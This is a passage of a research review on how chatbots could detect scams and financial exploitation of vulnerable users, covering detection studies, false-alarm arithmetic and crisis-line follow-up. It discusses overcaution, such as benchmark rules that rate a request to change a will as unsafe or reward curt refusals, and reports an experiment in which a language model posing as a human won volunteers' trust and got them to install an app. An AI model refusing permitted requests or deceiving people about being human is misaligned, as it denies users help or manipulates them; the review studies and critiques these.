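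One example of an unsafe request is from someone who wants to quickly rewrite a will in favour of a granddaughter because she is the one who truly cares. The granddaughter could be pressuring them, or it could be a sound decision by someone who knows the family well, like the grandmother's gift to her greedy grandson. A chatbot could reasonably suggest seeing a solicitor, but it has no grounds for treating the wish itself as a danger.

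For scams, knowing the user's age adds little. In another example, a 75-year-old asks how to let a caller from "Microsoft" take control of the computer, which would be just as foolish at 35. The researchers meant to include only risks that fall disproportionately on older people, and they list "scam susceptibility" among the traits that distinguish the old from the young, but the evidence for that is weak. In the banking-app experiment by Akesson and colleagues, for instance, participants over 55 fell for no more frauds than those under 35.

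The paper's criteria for a safe response are inconsistent. It says that a safe response must explicitly acknowledge the user's age-related vulnerability, but the judging models were instructed to check only whether the response names the relevant risk. Under the stated rule, a chatbot that told the 75-year-old "Microsoft doesn't make calls like this, so hang up" would fail unless it also mentioned the user's age, which would reward condescension. The judging models' rule is more sensible, and the scores presumably reflect it, although the researchers who settled disagreements may have applied the stricter one.

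The written policy goes further and classifies any prompt that suggests a possible scam as unsafe unless the prompt contains a clear warning, whatever else the user asks. If the person has dementia or is confused, every request involving a financial, medical or legal decision is unsafe unless it only seeks information. English law presumes instead that the person can decide. The researchers were aware of the risk of overprotecting older people, since the policy lists telling them that online banking is too dangerous for them as an example of manipulative control. In their discussion of ethics, they advise developers to treat age as one cue among several, which is better than the rule they used for scoring.

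Sixty online volunteers judged a sample of requests and responses and mostly agreed with the labels. But they had read in their instructions that a request might be safe for a younger person and risky for an older one. Their agreement shows that people can apply this rule consistently, but it doesn't show that older people would accept it.

### A test with conversations in progress

Newer models have since replaced those that Fan and colleagues tested. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) included a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also measured false alarms. They wrote 300 conversations between a person looking for a flat and someone offering one. The offer was a scam in 240 of them and genuine in 60. Each model read each conversation in stages and, at up to five points, chose whether the renter should continue, verify something, heed a warning or stop.

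| Model | Scams in which it intervened | Genuine offers in which it intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |

All of Claude's interventions came before the scammer asked for documents or money. Its false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent represents one genuine conversation out of 60, so the true rate could be several times higher. Still, these results suggest that a good model can catch scams without often interrupting genuine conversations. Llama 3.1 missed more scams and raised more false alarms than GPT-4.1 mini. It also intervened almost twice as often when the scammer's wording was openly suspicious as when it was neutral, whereas Claude identified the problem equally well however polite the scammer was.

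The models also had to identify the problem: the person wasn't who they claimed to be, had no control over the flat, had offered too little proof, or wanted the renter to use an unauthorised payment route. Claude was right in 195 of its 231 interventions. It did worst when a real person had no right to let that flat, identifying the problem in only 16 of 60 cases. A renter who is given the wrong reason may check the wrong thing. If the chatbot warns that the agent may be an impostor and the agent turns out to be a real person, the renter may feel reassured and pay.

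This study also found that a model can identify a problem without acting on it. When GPT-4.1 mini read whole conversations at once, it correctly identified 31 of 60 impostors but advised the renter to continue in all 31 cases. However, GPT-4o named a fault in all 60 genuine conversations while also advising the renter to continue. A model may name a fault because the question prompts it to, so a correct diagnosis isn't always evidence that the model detected the impostor.

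Housing scams are easier to check than romance scams. Each of the researchers' scenarios can be checked against independent records, such as a staff directory or a register of authorised payment processors, but there is no comparable directory for an online fiancé who says he works on an oil rig. The models were also given the scammer's actual words, while a chatbot usually gets the victim's summary of them.

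### The friendly stage of a romance scam

Romance-baiting is a romance scam in which offenders build trust over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia. Most of the workers were trafficking survivors whom the syndicates had forced to write the messages. In one compound with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on first contact and building trust, and senior specialists then took over to get the money.

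The researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate or polish messages. None described a scam that a language model ran from start to finish. One reason was that trafficked labour was still cheaper.

The researchers had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week to test whether a language model could win people's trust. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was a language model. By the end, they trusted the model more (p = 0.007) and had sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten people (46 per cent) did so for the model and four (18 per cent) for the human.

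The human partners had only six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs, so they may have been less attentive than professional scammers. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings. Still, the result shows that a model can keep people's trust for a week, even when most of them are well educated.

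The researchers in the study also used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long conversations covering the early, friendly stages of a romance-baiting scam, and ran three common filters on them. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8 per cent of the conversations, Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0 per cent and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6 per cent. Every flag was for something unrelated to the scam. For example, a message that affectionately teased the victim about being awkward was flagged as harassment. The researchers therefore put the detection rate at zero.

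Llama Guard flagged 98 per cent of invented tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money. But the romance conversations had neither, because the researchers left out the stage at which the scammer asks for money. The filters also check one message at a time, and a message like "I'm rooting for you" is ordinary on its own. Before the scammer asks for money, any evidence of a scam would have to come from the pattern of messages over days.

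### Scams that unfold over many messages

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector that looks for signs of a scam as a conversation develops. After the first three messages, a language model summarizes the conversation, notes who the sender claims to be and who they seem to be, and rates the threat. It updates the summary every five messages if nothing seems wrong and every two if the threat is high. Another step uses the summary and the latest messages to decide whether the conversation is heading for a scam. The detector can therefore connect a claim from the first day with a contradiction weeks later without rereading the whole conversation.

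Remembering earlier messages clearly helps a detector catch romance scams. In a test on 83 real conversations with romance scammers, half of them longer than 469 messages, one detector flagged all 83, typically by the sixth message. A version that looked only at the last six messages of each conversation caught 48 per cent, and one that judged each message separately caught about 7 per cent.

The perfect score doesn't show that the detector can tell scams from genuine conversations, because the collection contains no genuine ones. A detector that flagged every stranger would also have caught all 83. The scammers were writing to a researcher who was collecting their messages and may have replied differently from someone falling in love. Six messages is also too early for a courtship to have developed. The detector may have recognised a stock character, such as the lonely army officer, or it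 may flag strangers in general.

The false-alarm tests only partly settle this. The detector wrongly flagged 4 of 150 ordinary conversations (2.7 per cent) and 5 of 76 that the researchers had written to resemble the opening of a scam (6.6 per cent). It did worst on harmless wrong-number messages that turned into a chat, flagging two out of ten. The 76 conversations covered recruiters, bank alerts, relatives who needed money and five other situations, but not two people who meet on a dating site and get on well. For a chatbot, that is the most important case to test, because a false alarm would cast doubt on a real relationship.

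In *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried much smaller models that could run on a phone, which would keep private conversations on the device. They used ChatGPT to write 600 training conversations and 40 test conversations about investments, charities and technical support, each two to eight exchanges long. A different language model rated the risk after each exchange from 0 (harmless) to 10 (confirmed scam), and the small models learned to predict these ratings from the conversation so far.

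The best of four models was off by 1.56 points on average. It came within one point in 24 of the 40 test cases and missed by five or more in five. On this scale, 4 means "uncertain" and 6 means "high risk", so even a typical error could change the advice. The next-best model often overrated harmless conversations, sometimes giving them an 8 or 9, and the other two were too unreliable to use. But small models can do well at related tasks. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which concerns scam phone calls, commercial models had an average false-positive rate of 24 per cent, while a smaller, fine-tuned model had a rate of 2 per cent.

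Synthetic conversations make all such figures hard to interpret. In the phone study, one language model wrote the scams and another rated their danger, so a low error means only that the small model agreed with the second model's ratings. Invented scammers also tend to stick to the point, whereas real conversations have interruptions, jokes, changes of subject and days of silence. A detector trained on invented dialogues may miss a scam that develops less directly. Ghafariasl and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test on real conversations. They did write matching harmless versions of their scams, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by spotting words like "investment".

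*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot on the messaging app Line that assigns whatever a user sends it to one of seven stages of a romance scam, from looking for a partner to being defrauded again afterwards. In a test on 152 real snippets from Reddit, it chose the right stage for 100 (66 per cent). It correctly identified grooming in 43 of 58 cases, but the first request for money, which the paper calls "the sting", in only 8 of 28.

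The chatbot mistook all 20 of the other first requests for later ones. This is understandable, because it's impossible to tell from a sentence about replacing a broken phone whether the sender has asked for money before. The mistake matters for warnings, which are most valuable before the first payment, because a chatbot that can't recognise a first request can't treat it differently. For many other purposes it hardly matters, since the chatbot still noticed a scammer asking for money. Liu and colleagues write that their chatbot will "definitely" do better with the whole conversation, which is plausible but untested.

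They also tested no snippets from genuine relationships, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Many of the snippets came from victims or relatives who already knew about the scam. Someone who writes that a "fake soulmate" needs money for taxes has already largely recognized the scam, whereas a victim who still believes in the relationship would write that her fiancé is having trouble with the tax office.

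### What scam coaching would look like

Scammers coach victims on what to tell bank staff, and they could do the same for a chatbot. None of these studies included a coached user, so any claim about coached chatbot users has to be based on the bank cases.

Scammers might coach victims most effectively by telling them to leave out details, which requires no lying. One of GrandGuard's unsafe requests comes from a user who has met a financial adviser online, has agreed to move money into a "special bond" and wants to know how to add a payee. If the user left out the adviser and the bond, only an everyday question about adding a payee would remain, and no detector could find the scam in it. Scammers could also discredit the chatbot in advance by saying that it has been instructed to talk people out of cryptocurrency, much as scammers in ANZ's account discredited banks.

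Coaching may also leave evidence in the victim's chatbot conversations. A victim coached to tell the bank that the money is for a new roof might ask the chatbot to make the story more convincing. The chatbot would then have both the real purpose and the false one in the same conversation, while a teller hears only the finished story. This is probably one of the strongest signals a chatbot can get. Some requests like this are innocent, such as when someone is embarrassed about a legal but private purchase, but a person who wants help misleading their own bank about a payment usually has a problem of some kind.

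A chatbot that suspects exploitation has less leverage over the user than Wang had over her customer at DBS, who couldn't get his account released without talking to her. A user who dislikes a chatbot's questions can start a new conversation, leave out the fiancé and get the letter written. Memory across conversations would make this harder, but would also require keeping a record of the user's love life and finances.

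### Does the chatbot need to know who the user is?

A chatbot could try to work out whether a user is old, lonely or confused and be more careful with those who are. Or it could ignore such traits and look for signs of exploitation, such as a partner the user has never met asking for money in secret. The detectors by Xu and colleagues and by Adnan and colleagues both take the second approach, and got their results from the conversation alone, without a profile of the person.

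One way to choose between the two is to remove the trait from the message and see whether the right answer changes. If a user is about to pay customs fees for a fiancé she has never met, the right answer is the same whether she is 30 or 80, and whether she has twenty friends or none. Loneliness may help explain how she got into this position, but it isn't evidence that the fiancé is fake. Lonely people also meet real partners online, so a chatbot that was more suspicious of lonely users would be wrong about many of them.

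Guessing at users' traits would also create a risk. According to Gressel and colleagues, scam operations screen people for wealth, loneliness and lack of scepticism before spending weeks on them. A company that labelled its users by these traits would hold the list that these operations work to compile, and scammers could get it through a leak or a dishonest employee.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best argument for paying attention to the user. The study collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another language model rate its safety from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the judge scored the advice about 5, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone ill, isolated and in debt, it scored the same advice 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Including as many as five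 personal details in the question, even the ones people said they would be most likely to mention, didn't fully close the gap.

The exact scores depend on the judging model, and the researchers didn't check its ratings against those of human experts. But their main point is surely right. Advice to put spare cash into shares may suit someone with savings but ruin someone with debts, and a chatbot that considers only the question will sometimes miss this difference.

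A chatbot doesn't have to guess about debts, illness or dependence on a carer. It can use these facts when the user mentions them, or ask when they matter. They indicate how badly a loss would hurt the user, but whether a fiancé is real has to be judged from what he has said and done. Someone about to send her last £2,000 needs more help than someone who can spare it, even if the evidence against their fiancés is the same.

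*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, sorts users' messages by what they disclose, such as distress over money or a request for help, instead of by who the users are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of vulnerability and dependence in real conversations with a chatbot, and finds that conversations with more of these signs have more potential to weaken the user's control over their own beliefs and decisions. That finding is a reason to notice when a user describes a crisis or says that the chatbot is all they have, but not a reason to estimate the user's age.

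Cognitive impairment is the hardest case because it can change what a person understands, and the person may not mention it. But Thongbue Wongbandue told Meta's chatbot about his stroke and his doubts, and that was enough to call for an honest answer without any estimate of his age or mental state.

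## How many false alarms would a chatbot raise?

The better detectors in these studies misclassified only a few per cent of test items. But danger is far rarer in ordinary use than in the tests, so even that error rate can produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

### From accuracy to correct alarms

The positive predictive value depends on the base rate, p, and on two properties of the detector. Sensitivity, s, is the share of victims whom it flags, and specificity, t, is the share of other users whom it leaves alone. The detector correctly flags a share sp of all users and wrongly flags a share (1 − t)(1 − p), so

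positive predictive value = sp / [sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)]

GrandGuard's fine-tuned filter was 96.2 per cent accurate on single requests. Suppose a detector were that accurate for both victims and other users, and screened one million users, of whom 1,000 were victims. It would flag 962 victims and miss 38. It would also wrongly flag 3.8 per cent of the other 999,000 users, or 37,962 people. Only 962 of its 38,924 alarms, about 2.5 per cent, would be correct. If 1 per cent of users were victims, it would flag 9,620 victims and 37,620 others, and about 20 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

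Catching more victims would barely raise the share of correct alarms. With a base rate of one in a thousand, even a chatbot that caught every victim would be right in only 2.6 per cent of its alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.8 to about 0.1 per cent.

A detector can get that low by flagging only blatant cases. OpenAI's moderation tool caught just 5.7 per cent of GrandGuard's unsafe requests, but it wrongly flagged fewer than one safe request in a thousand, judging by the precision that Fan and colleagues report. With 1,000 victims among a million users, it would flag 57 victims, miss the other 943, and wrongly flag about 630 other people. About 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct, three times the share for the fine-tuned filter.

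### How common is the danger?

Both base rates in the example are assumptions, and no company seems to have published the share of its chatbot's users who are being exploited. The FBI received about a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, or roughly three for every 1,000 Americans. That figure excludes unreported crimes but includes every type of online crime over a whole year, so it shows only that one in a thousand is a plausible guess.

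AI companies have published a little about other dangers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, so 0.15 per cent would be about 1.2 million people.

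The next table applies the 96.2 per cent detector to these rates. OpenAI's own systems will have different error rates, which it hasn't published.

| Base rate | Source | Correct alarms per million screened | False alarms per million screened | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | GrandGuard's test | 481,000 | 19,000 | 96% |
| 1% | Assumption | 9,620 | 37,620 | 20% |
| 0.15% | Weekly users, suicidal planning or emotional attachment | 1,443 | 37,943 | 3.7% |
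| 0.1% | Assumption | 962 | 37,962 | 2.5% |
| 0.07% | Weekly users, psychosis or mania | 673 | 37,973 | 1.7% |
| 0.03% | Messages, emotional attachment | 289 | 37,989 | 0.8% |

The last row is lower because most of an attached user's messages show no sign of attachment. A detector that classifies individual messages therefore has a rarer target than one that classifies users.

OpenAI had to detect these conversations to count them, so its estimates are subject to the same errors as alarms. If its system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of users, a measured rate of 0.15 per cent could mean a true rate of about 0.05 per cent. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly and that its estimates may change materially. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy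 people than sick ones.

A chatbot can raise the base rate by screening only riskier conversations. Suppose it looked for exploitation only when a user mentioned sending money to someone they had never met, and one in ten of those users was a victim. The same detector's alarms would then be correct 74 per cent of the time. But it would probably flag a larger share of innocent users in this group, because their conversations would look more like scams. If that share doubled to 7.6 per cent, 58 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Frontier Economics found that the extra checks on British payments also fall mainly on riskier ones, such as payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

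### Many conversations with the same person

A chatbot that screens every conversation has many chances to be wrong about the same user. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, about 26 per cent of users would have at least one false alarm in 300 harmless conversations (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Somebody who talks to a chatbot every day would reach that number within a year. GrandGuard's filter judges single requests, and at a false-alarm rate of 3.8 per cent per request, half of users who made only harmless requests would set it off within 18 requests.

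These calculations assume that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A woman who supports her parents in Ghana may mention it every month and set off the same alarm each time. A million users with 300 conversations each would still get about 300,000 false alarms, but the alarms would fall on fewer people. Those people would find the chatbot much more annoying than the average number of alarms per user suggests, and the banking-app experiment with deliberate false alarms was too short to show how they would react.

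Waiting for a second alarm before acting would help with random errors. If the errors were independent, only about 4 per cent of users would have two or more false alarms over 300 conversations. But waiting would not help the woman with parents in Ghana, whose conversations the detector misclassifies in the same way each time. It would also delay help for a victim who mentions the scam only once.

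### Ratios reported by banks

The scams that banks look for are even rarer than one in a thousand. UK Finance, in a paper that argues for longer payment holds, calculates that one in 10,188 Faster Payments in 2021 was an authorised payment scam. Banks' systems raised alerts on 0.04 to 0.2 per cent of payments, or about 4 to 20 alerts for every reported scam.

That isn't a true false-positive ratio. The trade association doesn't count scams that banks prevented, so some of the alerts without a matching scam were probably correct. But some of the reported scams may never have set off an alert.

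A trial by Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, gives a more direct figure. *Pay.UK’s fraud detection pilot exceeds expectations detecting over £112m worth of fraud* (2024) reports that three technology companies trained models on past payments and detected 40 per cent more fraud on average, at a false-positive rate of "5:1". This presumably means five false alarms for each correct one, so about 17 per cent of alarms would be correct. These figures come from Pay.UK, which is promoting the service, and results on past data may not hold once scammers adapt.

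Still, 17 per cent is much better than 2.5 per cent, even though scam payments are about ten times rarer than the victims in the worked example. If scams were as rare in the trial's data as in UK Finance's, the models wrongly flagged at most one genuine payment in 2,000. GrandGuard's filter wrongly flagged about one safe request in 26. Without access to the account, a chatbot may not match the payment models.

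### How sure should a chatbot be before it acts?

Whether 2.5 or 17 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after the alarm. Let q be the probability that a flagged user really is a victim, B the benefit of intervening when the suspicion is right, and C the cost when it is wrong. On average, intervening gains

qB − (1 − q)C

compared with doing nothing. This is positive when q is greater than C/(B + C), which is therefore the threshold for acting. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the units can be arbitrary.

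Nobody has measured B or C for a chatbot, so the values in the next table are invented to show how the threshold moves. They are based on the assumption that a mistaken question briefly irritates the user, while a mistaken alert to a relative permanently reveals something private. A mistaken report could lead to a police visit or an investigation of someone's mental capacity. B should account for the chance that the intervention fails, so the hotline message has no higher a B than the question, because few people in a scam seem to call.

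| Action | B | C | Threshold | Justified at 2.5%? | Justified at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Hotline message | 10 | 0.5 | 5% | No | Yes |
| Alert to a relative | 50 | 50 | 50% | No | No |
| Report to the authorities | 100 | 400 | 80% | No | No |

If 2.5 per cent of the people a chatbot flags are victims, questioning everyone it flags bothers about 39 other people for each victim. At 0.1 units of harm each, their irritation adds up to 3.9, less than the benefit of 10. Alerting relatives instead would do nearly 2,000 units of harm through those 39 mistakes, for a benefit of 50. The same detector can therefore be accurate enough to justify questioning users but far from accurate enough to justify alerting their relatives.

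The formula compares each action with doing nothing, but a chatbot that could alert a relative could also ask the user a question. With the values above, alerting is better than asking only when q exceeds about 56 per cent. Asking also does more harm the tenth time than the first, especially if the user stops confiding in the chatbot.

A larger possible loss lowers the threshold for calling a relative. If an alert could save someone's life and B were 1,000 instead of 50, the threshold would fall from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. This is a reason to treat suicide risk differently from a suspected romance scam, even when the evidence is equally weak. A mistaken alert also does less harm if the user named a trusted contact in advance, because they have already accepted that one might happen.

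Companies seem to set a high threshold for involving the police. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. It made just over 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI hasn't said how many referrals led to charges or proved mistaken.

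Rijo describes a case that shows how large C can be. After OpenAI passed information to the FBI, police in Brazil arrested a farmer and accused him of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child if the farmer is guilty, but if he is innocent, a false alarm led to those 54 days in custody.

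### What a human reviewer adds

A company can reduce false alarms by having a person check each alarm before the company acts on it. The reviewer works with a much higher base rate than the detector, because the detector has already removed most users who are not victims. Suppose reviewers are right 95 per cent of the time about both victims and others. They would pass on 914 of the 962 victims flagged in the original example, and 1,898 of the 37,962 other people flagged. The share of correct alarms would rise from 2.5 to about 33 per cent. With a base rate of 1 per cent, it would rise from 20 to 83 per cent, which meets even the strictest threshold in the table.

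Real reviewers would probably do worse. They read the same words the detector processes, without whatever the user left out, so a draft of a novel that triggered a false alarm may mislead them too. A reviewer who finds one victim in every 40 cases may also start dismissing alarms out of habit. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Judging a response is a different task from judging whether a user is in danger, but this level of agreement suggests that 95 per cent is optimistic.

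Review would also let strangers read private conversations about love and money from nearly 38,000 users per million who were in no danger. With 800 million users, the detector in the example would raise about 31 million alarms each time it screened everyone. If each alarm took five minutes to review, a company that screened weekly would need about 65,000 full-time reviewers. The company would almost certainly make the first stage stricter instead, so that it raised fewer alarms but missed more victims.

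OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a two-stage system of this kind for users who may be at risk of suicide. When the automated monitor detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the person they named. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send that person a short message, which gives the general reason but no details of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour and acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

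A review within an hour would be quick enough for most romance scams, which last for months, but too slow for someone on the phone to a scammer posing as a sheriff. Banks can take longer because they can hold the payment during the review, whereas a chatbot's user can pay before the reviewer has finished. At one firm described by UK Finance, staff resolved 92 per cent of confirmed scam alerts on the same day, while 3 per cent took more than two days.

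The gentle question can also serve as a second stage, which needs no reviewer and adds almost no delay. Suppose the chatbot asks a flagged user whether she has met her fiancé in person, and 90 per cent of victims but only 5 per cent of other flagged users say no. Among those who say no, the probability of exploitation rises from 2.5 to about 31 per cent. This is nearly as high as with the imaginary reviewers, because the answer adds new evidence instead of reassessing the old. Scammers can coach victims to lie, but a victim who sees the chatbot as her helper has less reason to lie to it than to her bank.

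Whichever second stage a company chooses, it often won't find out whether an alarm was correct. UK Finance describes a bank that cancels suspicious payments if it can't resolve its doubts by the next working day, which happened with 38 per cent of its alerts. Customers resubmitted the payment in 8 per cent of all alerts, and in the other 30 per cent the bank never learned whether they had decided not to pay or had paid some other way. A chatbot company would know even less about a user who closed the conversation and didn't come back.

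## Which of these measures would work in a chatbot?

A bank can refuse to release a customer's money, but an ordinary chatbot controls only its own side of the conversation. But users come to the chatbot for help, and they may mention a relationship weeks before the first payment. Most of the measures from finance can be adapted to use these advantages. Companies have described such measures mainly for users at risk of suicide, so most of the evidence on chatbots concerns that group.

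### The teller's conversation

India Pitts could keep her customer talking in the Columbus branch partly because the woman needed cash that only the bank could give her. A chatbot has no cash to withhold, but its user also wants something from it and may answer a few questions to get it.

Suppose the woman whose engineer fiancé has equipment stuck in customs asks a chatbot for a persuasive letter to her credit union, so that she can borrow £8,000 for him. The chatbot could refuse because the request looks like a romance scam. It could write the letter and add a line about being careful with people met online. Or it could ask about the fiancé first and offer to keep the draft until the next day.

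| Response | If the fiancé is a scammer | If he is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | She asks again without mentioning him, or uses another chatbot | She gets no help and hears that her partner may be a criminal |
| Generic warning, then the letter | She gets a better letter and a warning she has probably seen before | She is slightly annoyed |
| Questions and an offer to pause | She may notice a contradiction, and has a day to check his story | She spends a few minutes answering and may wait a day |

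A refusal at least keeps the chatbot from helping a scammer. But she also learns from it to leave out the fiancé and ask for a letter about "home improvements", and it may seem to confirm his warnings about outsiders. Benchmarks may not discourage such refusals. Under Fan and colleagues' scoring rules, a curt refusal that mentions romance scams would score as well as a patient series of questions.

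The generic warning is probably the worst of the three for a real victim, because she gets a letter that makes the loan more likely.

The chatbot should ask its questions one at a time, because a list of six would look like a form. It might begin, as Pitts did, with an open question, such as how the customs problem came up. Suppose she answers that they have written to each other every day for five months, that he has had to cancel two visits, and that he needs the money by Friday. The chatbot could then ask whose idea the loan was, and then whether he wants her to keep it private. If her answers point to a scam, it should tell her so plainly and suggest a check that doesn't depend on him, such as looking up the customs authority's number herself and asking whether it collects charges the way he describes. A video call with him would prove less, because scammers can now fake those.

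If she still wants the letter, the chatbot could write a truthful one, asking for a loan to help a fiancé she has never met, and refuse only to disguise the purpose. The loan officer can ask more questions and, unlike the chatbot, can withhold the money. A careless lender might approve the loan anyway, and the letter would probably be unsafe by Fan and colleagues' criteria. Writing it still seems better than refusing, if the loan officer would then get a letter saying the money is for home improvements.

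This comparison is based on reasoning rather than a trial. The nearest working example is ARC, a voice assistant that leads people through memory exercises, reminiscence and plans for keeping active. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how 80 people aged 65 to 80 tried it over three days. If someone mentions possible financial exploitation, ARC is instructed to warn them against sharing money or personal information, encourage them to check with people they trust, and steer the conversation back to the session.

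The researchers did not evaluate this safeguard, and a written instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. ARC delivered only 54 per cent of the required therapeutic components in the sessions on physical wellness and 59 per cent in those on social wellness, according to a language model's labels of the transcripts. Returning to the session also seems a mistake, because someone who has just mentioned sending money to a stranger needs to stay on that subject.

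LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 residents of an American independent-living facility, aged 70 to 94. Many said they already rang relatives to verify suspicious claims, though some pointed out that this fails if they can't reach anyone immediately. In a romance scam, the person the victim trusts most may be the scammer, so a chatbot should suggest checking with somebody who knew the victim before the relationship began.

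### Buttons instead of warnings

On payment screens, visible exit options prevented more fraud than text warnings did. A chat window can show buttons as easily as a banking app can. ChatGPT already offers distressed users local helplines through one-click messages, which OpenAI set up with ThroughLine. The woman with the loan letter might see buttons to save the draft until tomorrow, call her bank, or continue. In Britain, the bank button could dial 159.

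A Dutch trial suggests that buttons may matter more than wording for helplines too, although it was designed to test wording. About 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the national suicide-prevention helpline. About 70 per cent score as having severe thoughts, but fewer than a tenth of those people go on to the contact page. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 people with severe thoughts, excluding those already very likely to get in touch. They asked each person what was stopping them, then randomly assigned half to read a message tailored to their answer and half to read general advice.

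At the end, everyone had to choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Among those who finished, 33.1 per cent of the tailored group and 35.7 per cent of the other group chose the helpline, so the tailoring made no detectable difference. Both shares are more than three times the usual one, partly because the participants had volunteered for a study and over a third dropped out. But even if none of the dropouts would have chosen the helpline, the shares would be 20 and 24 per cent. Having to choose may have led more people to press the helpline button.

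That comparison is loose, and pressing a button isn't the same as talking to a counsellor. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't find out who later contacted it. Older participants also pressed the button less often. To limit warning fatigue, a chatbot should show such buttons only in conversations with some sign of danger.

### What happens after a crisis-line message

Fraud hotlines seem to help most when somebody else starts the call, as Pitts did. Chatbots usually just give the number. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues sent scripted messages about suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots from eight companies. In 99.7 per cent of 2,550 conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, and nearly all of these replies named a specific service.

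The scripted user then declined the help up to ten times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. Neither approach looks right. The Claude models kept asking about the user's safety but rarely mentioned anyone else who could help. Gemini repeated its referrals, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies. Across all the chatbots, only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help (2 per cent) asked what was stopping the user from doing so.

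The newer version gave up sooner in all five product lines that Nepal and colleagues tested in two versions. Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered a refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That may comfort someone in distress, but a scam victim whose fiancé has cut her off from her family doesn't need a second private confidant.

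The study tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that companies may add to their apps. It also used a scripted user, so it can't show whether persistence leads anyone to call.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it. One grew frustrated with the suggestions and went to sleep. But 20 per cent sought professional care and 18 per cent talked to a friend, relative or other peer.

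This doesn't show that helpline messages are useless. Of the 53 people, only four described active suicidal thoughts, nearly all were under 46, and just over half had never tried a helpline in any crisis. There was also no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the chatbots influenced the people who did seek help.

Ajmani and colleagues propose "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user pick one person to contact and work out what to say. This seems well suited to scam victims, who often keep quiet because they expect to be blamed. A chatbot could help the woman write the first two sentences of a message to her daughter. The Dutch result is a reason not to expect too much, since addressing people's reasons for not calling didn't make them more likely to press the helpline button. But a chatbot, unlike a fixed message, can respond to what the person says next.

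Bringing a human directly into the chat has risks. A draft Chinese rule would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make matters worse. A chatbot could avoid this by asking whether the user wants to speak to an adviser now, and connecting them only if they agree.

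### Raising the subject again

Letters to past victims had the best results when sent as a series of five, and a chatbot can follow up more cheaply because the user comes back on her own. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, it could ask a week later whether the equipment ever cleared customs. A recovery scammer would find this question harder to imitate than a letter or phone call because it would appear in an app she already uses.

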